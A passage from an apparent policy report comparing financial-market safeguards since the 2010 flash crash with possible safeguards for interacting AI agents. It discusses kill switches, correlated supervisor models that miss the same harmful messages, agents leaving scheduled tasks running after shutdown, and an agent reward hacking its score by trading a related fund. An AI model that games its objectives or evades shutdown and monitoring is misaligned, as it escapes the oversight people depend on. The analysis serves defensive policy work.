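The other difficulty is dividing responsibility among several agents. A common legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Suppose three programs each sell 40 contracts and the price collapses once total sales pass 70. Any two of the programs are enough to cause the collapse, so each operator can truthfully say that it would have happened without their program. Courts can handle some cases like this, but their methods were not designed for thousands of programs that each contribute a little.

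An investor who sold shares during the 2010 flash crash at 59 per cent below their earlier price had no right to have the trade cancelled. The regulators' final report said that the "interaction between automated execution programs and algorithmic trading strategies" could quickly erode liquidity, as quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This may be a good explanation, but it doesn't identify anyone the investor could sue. Waddell & Reed was free to sell its contracts, and market makers were free to pause. Navinder Sarao had clearly broken the law by spoofing, but orders like his had only a tiny measured effect on the price.

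Existing law partly addresses this problem through joint and several liability, which allows an injured person to recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. That party must then seek contributions from the rest, so the victim does not have to work out each party's share. This only helps once a court has decided that the parties were responsible, and operators in different countries may be hard to sue together.

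Even inexact liability could change behaviour. In the example of the fifty firms, slowing down saves a firm money once it bears more than 10 per cent of the loss it could have prevented. A court that could only roughly estimate each firm's contribution might still make the firm bear more than that share. If firms had to pay regardless of fault, courts would not need to decide whether they had taken reasonable care, but the rule could also discourage useful activity. Market makers who expected to pay for a crash might leave the market earlier.

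### What 272 experts said

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI, including multi-agent risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 of them claimed expertise in multi-agent risk.

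The researchers asked how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to society. They classed a financial loss of between $100 million and $10 billion as "severe". Sellers' losses in the flash crash would be severe rather than catastrophic, even on the deliberately high estimate of $4.4 billion.

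Multi-agent risk was not among the five risks with the highest average severity. With pragmatic safeguards in place, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five. Multi-agent risk was not one of those five, so its figure was between 5 and 10 per cent.

In written comments, the experts disagreed about the nature of the problem. One feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not switch the agents off to find a fault. Another thought that multi-agent systems mainly worsened other risks, and that controls on each deployed system could deal with much of the danger. A third asked who could audit a hundred or more linked agents across the United States, Europe and Asia.

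The experts were much clearer about who should act. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they assigned high or primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable and gave them at most moderate responsibility. They disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. One expert argued that these companies could require agents to prove their identity before making sensitive requests.

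Saeri and colleagues asked experts who ought to act and who was able to, but combined the answers in a single rating, so the results do not show that the experts thought developers could solve the problem alone. They argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a developer that slows down bears the loss while society receives most of the benefit. They also warn that responsibility shared among many parties may end up with none of them, which they call an "accountability sink".

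The probabilities deserve less weight than the ratings of responsibility. The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a proven record, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that such people may be more worried than other experts. At least four contributors to the report by Hammond and colleagues also took part in the survey, so the two works are not fully independent. The responsibility ratings are judgements about who should act, and a survey cannot show that such judgements are right.

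### Who has more influence than a single firm?

A few model developers may have influence over most agents. If one company's model runs a large share of them, that company can change how all of those agents behave with a single update. This is the best argument against the claim that developers are powerless, and it is strongest for contagion, because a model that is harder to fool can stop an instruction from spreading.

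As a developer's market share falls, its influence over interactions between agents falls faster. If 80 per cent of agents use its model and agents meet at random, both agents in a pair use it 64 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent of agents use it, that drops to 16 per cent. Developers of open models have even less control after release, because anyone can download and modify the models.

A model update may also leave unchanged the part of the system that causes the harm, such as the selling rules in Kohli's simulated market. Operators, not the model's developer, choose those rules.

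The owner of a venue, such as an exchange or an online marketplace, avoids several of the obstacles that a single developer or operator faces. It can set rules for everyone who uses the venue, see all the activity on its own systems, pause buyers and sellers together, and exclude those who break its rules. During the 2010 flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not need any trading firm's consent to stop trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

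A venue can enforce its rules only on activity that takes place there. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share in 2010, brokers could send their orders elsewhere. Venues also compete for customers, so a strict one may lose business to a lax one. Agents that deal with one another by email may have no common venue.

Large firms also have more reason to be careful, because they bear more of the loss. In the example above, a firm with 2 per cent of the common loss will not slow its agents down, but a firm with 30 per cent will, because it saves $3 million at a cost of $1 million. A market with three equal firms might need no outside rule. If large firms have more agents to slow down, both the cost and the benefit grow, and a firm's share of the loss still has to exceed 10 per cent.

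Firms below that share would continue as before and benefit from the larger firms' restraint. If forty small firms account for a tenth of all trading, the large firms' caution may be enough to slow the market, but if they account for most of it, only a rule that applies to all of them would work.

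## Safeguards in financial markets since 2010 and how they performed

After the flash crash, American regulators relied mainly on rules that apply to everyone in a market. Exchanges now block trades far from a share's recent price, and they halt the whole market after a very large fall. Other rules changed what firms must do before their orders reach an exchange. Later disturbances have tested most of these safeguards, and on one morning in August 2015 trading halts themselves caused problems.

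### Price bands for individual shares

At the time of the 2010 crash, each exchange and market maker had its own way of slowing trading, so a share could keep falling wherever trading continued. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told a Senate subcommittee about a plan to pause trading in any S&P 500 share across all markets for five minutes if its price moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes. The SEC approved a trial of this rule, the first to apply across markets, that June.

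When a price move triggers a trading pause, some investors may already have traded at a very bad price. In April 2013, exchanges began to replace these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band extends 5 per cent either side of that average for large companies' shares and 10 per cent for smaller companies'. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands.

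The LULD Plan gives the example of a large company's share at $25.00, which can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose sellers lower their best offer to $23.75:

1. The share enters a "limit state", and nobody can trade below $23.75.
2. Trading continues normally if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel their offers.
3. If neither happens, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange and can last another five minutes.

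The band moves with the five-minute average price. If the average falls to $24.00, the band runs from $22.80 to $25.20. A share can still lose much of its value in an afternoon, but it has to fall in steps, with time for buyers to arrive between them. Procter & Gamble's shares were at about $61.50 at 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010 and fell as low as $39.37. A 5 per cent band would at first have blocked any trade below about $58.40.

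The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the price-band system permanent. It reports that more than 90 per cent of limit states end within five seconds, so most shortages of buyers or sellers are evidently brief. SEC economists also found that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the earlier pauses had, though the result depended on the method. Another study found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares. The SEC replied that the study predated a correction to how exchanges set the first band of the day.

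The width of the bands is a matter of judgement, because wide bands let through trades at bad prices and narrow ones interrupt justified price changes. Until February 2020, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the trading day. The exchanges asked to narrow them, although historical data suggested that this could quadruple the number of limit states in that period for ordinary shares. They expected firms to adapt by quoting prices within the new bands.

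### Market-wide halts at 7, 13 and 20 per cent

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 and have changed the thresholds several times since. The history below comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

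| Year | Fall that triggers a halt | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points (then 12% or 19%) | Dow |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points | Dow |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% | Dow |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% | S&P 500 |

The exchanges set the 1998 thresholds high because the previous ones had stopped the market too easily. On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.54 per cent triggered a half-hour halt. Prices dropped again after trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day.

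The 2010 crash did not reach the higher thresholds then in force. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the crash came about 15 minutes later.

Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. A repeat of the 2010 crash would probably trigger the 7 per cent halt, but only after most of the fall had happened. In 2010 the Dow was down 3.9 per cent at 2:42 p.m. and 9.2 per cent five minutes later. The price bands on individual shares are the main protection against such a fast fall, and the market-wide halt is a backstop.

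### Placeholder quotes and cancelled trades

In November 2010, the SEC banned stub quotes, such as the one-cent bids and $100,000 offers seen in the flash crash. Market makers must now quote within a set distance of the best price in the market. For large companies' shares, the limit is 8 per cent during most of the day. The rule prevents trades at absurd prices but adds little liquidity, since a firm can comply by bidding for a small number of shares.

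The exchanges also changed how they cancel trades. On 6 May 2010, they chose the 60 per cent cut-off only after the market had closed, so a market maker could not know during the crash which of its purchases would stand. Under rules that the SEC approved that September, exchanges cancel trades at least 30 per cent away from a reference price when an event affects more than 20 securities. An investor who sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price that day would have got the shares back under these rules. Knowing the threshold in advance also gives market makers one less reason to withdraw. Price bands prevent many of these trades from happening.

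### Checks before an order reaches the market

Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) ended this by requiring brokers to run automatic checks, under their own control, on every order. The broker must reject any order that would exceed the customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit. It must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

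Such checks would probably not have stopped Waddell & Reed's program in 2010. The company could afford the sale, and its algorithm divided the 75,000 contracts into small orders that each looked ordinary.

In the European Union, the MiFID II rules have placed similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. A firm must test its algorithms before using them, monitor them as they trade, and have a kill switch that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. A kill switch is useful against a faulty program, but a market maker that uses one during a sudden fall withdraws its bids, as many did in 2010.

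The failure at Knight Capital, an American market maker, is an example of what these checks are meant to prevent. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new trading software on its eight servers but missed one. When trading opened on 1 August, that server ran old code that kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made millions of unintended trades and lost more than $460 million. A working limit on the firm's total orders could have stopped the trading. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the Market Access Rule. This was mostly not a multi-agent failure, because the fault and most of the loss were Knight's own.

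### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

Citigroup's mistake was also internal, but it moved share prices across Europe. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion across 349 shares. The FCA, the British conduct regulator, says Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion reach a selling algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later.

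Sweden's main share index fell 6.8 per cent in five minutes, and Germany's fell 1.6 per cent. At the low, European shares had lost about €300 billion, roughly 200 times the amount Citigroup had sold in error. Prices soon recovered. Trading was thin that day because of a British public holiday, and the shortage of buyers made the fall larger.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), issued by the British regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, explains why checks that existed did not work:

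- The order set off 711 alerts, but the window showed only 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss most of them without reading them all.
- Nothing blocked an order because of its total value, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had such a block.
- One monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and a team covering for absent colleagues did not react to 284 others.
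- Citigroup had tested its systems one by one, but not how an order passed through all of them.

The two regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million in total. The rules already required effective limits and full testing, and the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its controls since 2018. A safeguard that each firm must implement itself can fail if one firm does not comply, whereas an exchange can apply a price band to every order it receives.

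### A common record of trades

Investigators of the 2010 crash spent months combining records from many firms and exchanges, so in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the consolidated audit trail, a single database that tracks each order in US shares and options from entry to cancellation or trade. Firms began reporting to it in 2020.

There have been long disputes over the audit trail's cost and its storage of investors' personal details. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report some of those details, and that July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for funding the system, which was operating at the time. The system also does not cover futures, so if another crash began in the E-mini, regulators would still have to combine the audit trail's records with separate ones from Chicago.

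### The halts of 24 August 2015

American markets were under pressure before they opened on Monday 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in Asia. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-mini had dropped to its overnight limit, 5 per cent below Friday's close. After the open, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, an average of more than three each.

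Arbitrage normally keeps the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it holds. But that morning the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of its trading in nearly half of the shares that funds held. Traders could not tell what those funds were worth, and they might be unable to sell a fund they had bought if trading in it paused. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) that orderly trading in a fund depends on orderly trading in what it holds.

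The halts also slowed the recovery. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) counted 773 pauses after rises and 505 after falls. Many of the pauses therefore interrupted a rise, often one that followed a steep fall. The researchers worked for BlackRock, which manages many of these funds and had an interest in blaming the market's rules.

Missing share prices cannot explain all of the disruption. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, although every Nasdaq share had opened on schedule, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products did not pause. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared the funds that paused with those that did not. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Those whose order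 books had thinned the most were five times as likely to pause as those whose books had thinned the least. These results suggest a familiar combination of sudden selling and missing bids. Because violent price moves trigger pauses, the study cannot show how much further disruption the pauses caused.

Trading in some funds paused again within a minute of reopening, according to the ICI, the American fund industry's association. In November 2017, exchanges changed the rules so that trading in a paused share or fund cannot resume anywhere until its listing exchange has held an auction. If buyers and sellers cannot agree within a set price range, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range. The market-wide halts of March 2020 partly tested these price ranges, because not every exchange then used them after such halts. Funds that reopened with price ranges were less likely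 to pause again in the next half-hour, though differences between the funds listed on each exchange could explain some of this.

### The four halts of March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent below its previous close on four days in March 2020, triggering the first market-wide trading halts since 1997. The table uses figures from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
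|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest point was communication between New York and Chicago. The Chicago exchange did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff waited for word on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. During these delays, traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts on share indices. Since October 2020, futures on the main indices have been set to reopen five minutes before shares after such a halt, to give investors a guide to prices.

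It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group concluded that they did, and that price swings returned to about their January level. Its analysis supports this mainly for exchange-traded funds. Swings in ordinary shares settled at about the level of the other turbulent days that spring. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. It found larger price swings and wider gaps between bids and offers just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares, so the halts appear to have brought in buyers. They did not stop the decline on 16 March, nor should they have, because the bad news about the economy was real.

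### Do traders rush to sell as a halt approaches?

Critics argue that circuit breakers can cause the fall they are meant to contain. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold and frightens others into selling. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The incentive to sell before a trading halt should be stronger when the halt would close the market for the day. Suppose an investor must sell shares today to repay a loan and will owe a $50,000 penalty if the market closes first. Selling slowly would bring in $5,000 more than selling at once, so the investor does better to sell slowly if the chance of an early closure is below 10 per cent, and immediately if it is higher. Each investor who hurries lowers the price and makes closure more likely for the rest. A 15-minute halt gives the investor little reason to hurry, because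 there is still time to sell afterwards.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the circuit breaker's threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's empirical analysis supports these predictions.

In January 2016, China introduced a system that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both thresholds were reached on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the system that week. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who could not sell before the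 first halt had good reason to rush when trading resumed. The American halts of 1997 had the same weakness, and the Working Group accepts that it may have added to the selling after the first halt.

Exchanges reply that nothing similar happened in the United States in 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), their international trade body, examined trading around the March halts and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them. The Working Group noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching the 7 per cent threshold for a halt, and that on the four halt days it fell further after trading reopened. It argues from this that the market was not drawn to the thresholds in particular.

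This last argument is weak. The magnet effect concerns how quickly prices fall as they approach a threshold, so a further fall after they reach it is little evidence either way. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls in March 2020 were large and seemed to speed up near the threshold. But falls may also speed up because bad news is spreading, and there was little trading before the halts to study. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so only the halt on 18 March followed a long approach to the threshold.

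Both sides can be right about the halts they studied. The magnet effect should be weak before a 15-minute halt if the next threshold is far away, and strong when reaching the next threshold would close the market. The Working Group draws no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which no fall has ever reached. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt triggered by volatility instead of a set price reduces the magnet effect, though traders would find such a rule harder to follow.

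### Halts after genuine news

Circuit breakers cannot distinguish a shortage of buyers from a change in what an asset is worth. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studied this problem in the E-mini around US inflation announcements from 2020 to 2025. As of July 2024, the Chicago exchange's rules paused trading in the contract for five seconds if the price moved more than 1.5 points within a millisecond or 4.5 points within a second. A surprising inflation figure can easily move the price that far.

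The researchers estimated how much each announcement should have changed the price, based on how the market had responded to observable features of the news across all the announcements. They compared this estimate with the actual change from before the announcement to after the market had settled. The two were usually close when there was no pause, but when there was one, the price was wrong much more often and had usually moved too far.

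The finding is evidence against the assumption that a short pause only delays the correct price by a few seconds, but it does not prove that the pauses caused the error. Pauses follow the most violent reactions, in which traders might have overshot anyway, and the estimated "right" price depends on the statistical model.

### Markets without a common halt

The reforms after 2010 mainly concerned shares and the futures linked to them, but the disturbance on 15 October 2014 was in US government bonds, on which much of the world's borrowing is based. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back, with no news to explain it. As in 2010, automated firms did much of the trading, the order book had thinned beforehand, and official investigators found no single cause. The price recovered without a trading halt, and the E-mini might have done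 the same in 2010.

Cryptocurrency exchanges had even fewer safeguards in common when prices collapsed on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. Many of their customers trade with borrowed money. When a customer's losses use up the collateral, the exchange's software closes the position, often by selling as prices fall, which can push prices lower and wipe out another customer's collateral. By widely reported counts, exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions within a day. Each exchange's software protected that exchange from unpaid debts, much as market makers' pauses protected individual firms in 2010.

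10x Research's *Are Circuit Breakers Coming to Crypto?* (2025), an investor newsletter, reported a debate afterwards about whether these exchanges should adopt halts. A halt on only one exchange could make matters worse, because its customers would be unable to sell there while the price kept falling elsewhere, and the software might close many of their positions as soon as trading resumed. A common halt would require competing exchanges in many countries to agree on a price, a threshold and a clock, and no regulator has authority over all of them.

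## Safeguards for AI agents run by different owners

Price bands and trading halts work in share markets partly because most orders pass through a few exchanges, and each trade has a price that the exchange can check. Regulators have legal authority over those exchanges, firms must keep records, and exchanges can cancel a bad trade afterwards. Few of these conditions hold for AI agents that shop, send messages or run software on the open internet.

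| | Trading on an exchange | Buying goods | Sending messages | Running software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common venue | A few exchanges | Many shops, but few card networks | Many services, and email has no centre | Many hosts, including a few large cloud companies |
| Common measure | Price | Price, though products differ | None | None |
| Power to stop everyone | Exchanges and regulators | Nobody, across all shops | Nobody, across all services | Nobody, across all hosts |
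| Records | Orders and trades | Split among shops, banks and operators | Split among services and operators | Split among hosts and operators |
| Undoing the harm | Exchanges can cancel trades | Cancelled orders and refunds | Corrections, but the reader may already have acted | Backups may restore files |

An AI agent that trades shares sends its orders to the same exchanges as any other program, so the existing price bands and halts apply to it too.

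A common measure, such as price, may be the hardest condition to reproduce outside financial markets. The Chicago exchange could pause E-mini trading in 2010 without knowing why the price was falling. Messages and software have no single equivalent number. Agents may send ten times as many messages because an error is spreading or because they have more work to do, and deleting a thousand files may be sabotage or routine cleaning. A safeguard therefore has to rely on an assessment of what the agents are doing, which is slower and more error-prone than checking a price.

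### Halts and kill switches

In the June 2026 speech, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need a safeguard that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this only as a suggestion for research. Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers still saw the speech as a potential change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

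Exchanges could run such a halt, but they would have to decide whether to stop only AI agents or everyone. Stopping only the agents would remove their bids from a falling market, just as market makers removed theirs in 2010 when they paused their own trading. A halt for everyone avoids this problem, and exchanges can already impose one. Such halts have a mixed record but have worked best when they covered all linked markets.

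Outside an exchange, the closest equivalent is a kill switch for each operator's agents. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, covers kill switches in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). They range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from agents to people. A gradual version suits an agent in the middle of a task. For example, abruptly stopping an agent that is booking a trip could leave the customer with flights but no hotel. The operator could instead let its agents finish or cancel current tasks but start no new ones.

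A model's developer can also stop agents by refusing their requests, provided the model runs on the developer's servers. It can't do this with an open model that operators have downloaded. Even an operator shutting down its own agent may miss scheduled tasks that the agent left running on other machines.

Stopping agents also leaves their work undone. When discussing cyberattacks, Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has aimed to allow since 2022. A bank that relies on agents to process payments would need a similar fallback before anyone could safely switch the agents off.

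### A false price for baby formula

Shopping agents would be hard to halt, as an invented case shows. Suppose a data service wrongly reports that the price of baby formula will double tomorrow. Households' shopping agents normally buy 2,000 tins an hour from five online shops of equal size. After reading the report, they try to buy 22,000 an hour. Each shop has 6,000 tins and would run out in about 82 minutes. As stocks fall, the shops' pricing programs raise their prices. Other agents take the higher prices as confirmation of the report and start buying too.

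Several companies could notice that something is wrong, but each sees only part of it.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A shop | Its formula orders rise elevenfold | Sales of formula in its own shop |
| A card network | Payments rise at several shops, but perhaps not for which product | Payments by agents it can identify |
| A model developer | Many requests about formula, if agents use its servers | All agents that use its servers |
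| An operator | The report and its own agents' orders | Its own agents |
| The data service | Its mistake, once somebody checks | The false report |

The shops are likely to notice the problem first, but the data service can best remove its cause. Tracing the problem back to the data service requires knowing what the agents read before they ordered, and only the agents' operators have that record.

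If one shop stops selling formula to agents, the agents order from the other four, which then run out in 65 minutes instead of 82. If two shops stop, the remaining three run out in 49 minutes. The shops would do better to stop together, but they are competitors, and no common authority can tell them all to halt.

A card network could act across all five shops at once, but far less precisely. Suppose agents make a million purchases an hour, counting each tin of formula as one purchase. If the network blocks all agents' payments, each hour it stops 49 ordinary purchases for every one of the 20,000 caused by the false report. Some of the blocked purchases will be medicines and train tickets. People can still shop for themselves, so the halt would most hurt people who rely on an agent because they find shopping difficult.

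Existing powers to delay payments would help little here. According to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), British payment firms may delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into sending the money. The formula shops are genuine and deliver what customers order, so the payments are mistakes, not this kind of fraud.

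When sales resume after a two-hour halt, 4,000 ordinary orders are waiting, along with up to 40,000 others if nobody has corrected the false report. The shops would need to publish a correction first and then accept the waiting orders gradually. Someone could also plant a false price to trigger the halt and disrupt the shops. If the report had been true, the halt would have stopped families from sensibly buying early.

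A limit of two tins of formula per customer would do less damage than a halt. Each shop could set one without identifying which customers were agents or knowing what caused the surge. Agents could get around it by ordering from all five shops, but stocks would last longer and most families could still buy some.

### Public aims in an agent's objectives

Breeden also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public-policy aims, such as keeping markets stable. One simple way to do this would be to subtract a share of other people's losses from the agent's score:

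score = owner's profit − w × losses to others

Here w is the weight that the agent gives to other people. In the earlier example of fifty trading firms, a firm that slows down its agent ends up $0.8 million worse off but saves the others $9.8 million. The agent would therefore choose to slow down if w were above 0.8/9.8, or about 0.08.

The calculation works only if the agent can estimate the losses in advance, and those losses depend on how other firms' agents react. An agent may also find a way to score well without achieving the intended goal, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the score counts only losses in the E-mini, the agent could sell a closely related fund instead.

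Owners would have little reason to choose an agent that gives up some of their profit, so a regulator would have to require the same minimum weight for everyone and check the settings of competing firms' agents. A common rule could itself cause correlated behaviour, for example if all the agents stopped selling at the same warning sign and then restarted together. No experiment has yet shown that such objectives would steady a market, though Breeden suggested that the Bank's simulations with other central banks could explore the idea.

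### Slower updates and fewer contacts

Hammond and colleagues propose staggering model updates so that a new fault does not reach every agent on the same day. If a developer updates 5 per cent of its agents a day and finds a fault after two days, only 10 per cent have it. A developer can stagger its own updates alone, but staggering updates across several developers would require an agreement or a rule.

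A small early release may not reveal failures that depend on how many agents share the fault. Suppose an update makes agents pass on a certain harmful instruction, while older versions always ignore it. Each agent contacts five others, and an updated agent accepts the instruction 80 per cent of the time. The reproduction number, R, is then:

R = 5 × 0.8 × share of agents updated

When 5 per cent of agents have the update, R is 0.2 and the instruction soon dies out. R passes 1 once more than a quarter have it. A developer that checked for problems only at 5 per cent would see no outbreak, and the fault would become dangerous later in the release. To catch the fault earlier, the developer would have to measure how often updated agents pass on instructions and then calculate what would happen at full scale.

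Staggering updates also conflicts with the need to fix security holes quickly. Breeden warned that attackers can study a released fix to find the weakness it repairs, then exploit that weakness on systems that have not installed the fix. Security fixes may therefore have to go out faster than other updates, even though a faulty one could do widespread damage.

Limiting contact between agents slows contagion. If each contact passes on an error 30 per cent of the time, cutting an agent's contacts from five to three lowers R from 1.5 to 0.9. The Financial Stability Board draft suggests that firms restrict their agents' dealings with other agents, data and systems until they are confident the agents can interact safely. Sparse connections also make it harder for a group to correct its mistakes, as Bisconti and colleagues point out, because they can block corrections as well as errors.

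### Asking a person first

Financial firms can limit what agents do with money by requiring human approval. The Financial Stability Board draft suggests that one or two people approve payments above a certain value. It also suggests that firms could keep agents from accessing payment systems directly and have a person make the payment.

This soon requires a lot of staff. If a bank's agents make a million payments a day and 1 per cent need approval, staff must review 10,000 payments. At two minutes each, that takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. With this workload, reviewers may approve everything without much thought, so the draft also advises firms to investigate staff who never reject or change an agent's recommendation. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action.

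Approval is also better at stopping one bad payment than many ordinary ones. In the formula case, each household's order would be far too small to need approval. A person who reviewed one might well approve it, because buying before a price rise looks sensible.

### Different models, and different overseers

Regulators could try to prevent agents from all making the same mistake by limiting how much of a market relies on one model. In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients across more AI providers helped when false news reached only one provider, but not in ordinary sell-offs. Such a limit might also force some operators to use worse models.

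The Financial Stability Board draft identifies reliance on common models, data or infrastructure as a possible cause of herding. It calls for each firm to manage its own dependence on outside suppliers, but this may not make the market more varied. For example, each bank could have a backup supplier while all the banks depend on the same two developers.

Variety may be more valuable among the systems that monitor agents. Some operators use supervisory models that can suspend other agents when something looks wrong, but Bisconti and colleagues warn that these supervisors can share the biases of the agents they watch. They recommend using several different sources of warning and clearly separating authority between supervisors.

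Suppose three supervisors each miss 10 per cent of harmful messages. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of harmful messages get past all three. If they all miss the same messages, 10 per cent still get through, and the extra two supervisors add nothing. Real supervisors probably fall in between. The recommendation is sensible, but Bisconti and colleagues had not yet tested their design.

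### Identifiers and activity records

Someone who receives a suspicious request from an agent often can't tell who runs the agent or whom to contact. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose shared technical systems that would link an agent's actions to the person or company responsible, shape how agents deal with one another, and help people detect and undo harmful actions. An agent's identifier could also carry a certificate confirming, for instance, that the agent had passed a safety test.

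In the formula case, shops could use identifiers to tell agents from human customers and to find the operators whose agents placed the unusual orders. Activity records could then show that these agents had all read the same report. The Financial Stability Board draft recommends giving agents identifiers and recording the tools and data they use, their reasoning at each decision, and how they judged whether they had succeeded.

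A bank can introduce such labels for its own agents immediately, but they have little value outside the bank unless others recognise them. A common scheme needs an issuer that checks who is behind each agent and can withdraw an identifier after abuse. Websites or payment firms must refuse agents without an identifier, or harmful operators will not register. An identifier can also be stolen, and it doesn't show whether someone has manipulated the agent since the identifier was issued.

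Detailed records create a privacy problem. A shopping agent's log may reveal its owner's illnesses, religion and debts. Operators could keep the logs themselves and hand over only the relevant part after an incident, but investigators would then have to collect records from many firms, as they did in 2010. A shared database would be faster to search but would expose far more people if someone broke into it. The long dispute over personal details in the American audit trail suggests that an agreement would take years, even with a regulator in charge.

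### Enclosed markets for agents

Another approach is to create venues for agents instead of safeguarding the whole internet. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe "sandbox economies" in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether people design them or they emerge on their own, and by how easily money and effects pass between them and the human economy. They expect that, without intervention, a large agent economy will emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

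The owner of an enclosed market could admit only agents with identifiers, record every deal and stop all trading at once. The owner could also limit how much money leaves the market. For example, if 1,000 operators trade in credits and each can exchange at most $500 of credits for money a day, no more than $500,000 a day can leave, whatever happens to prices inside. Together, these measures would restore most of the conditions found on an exchange.

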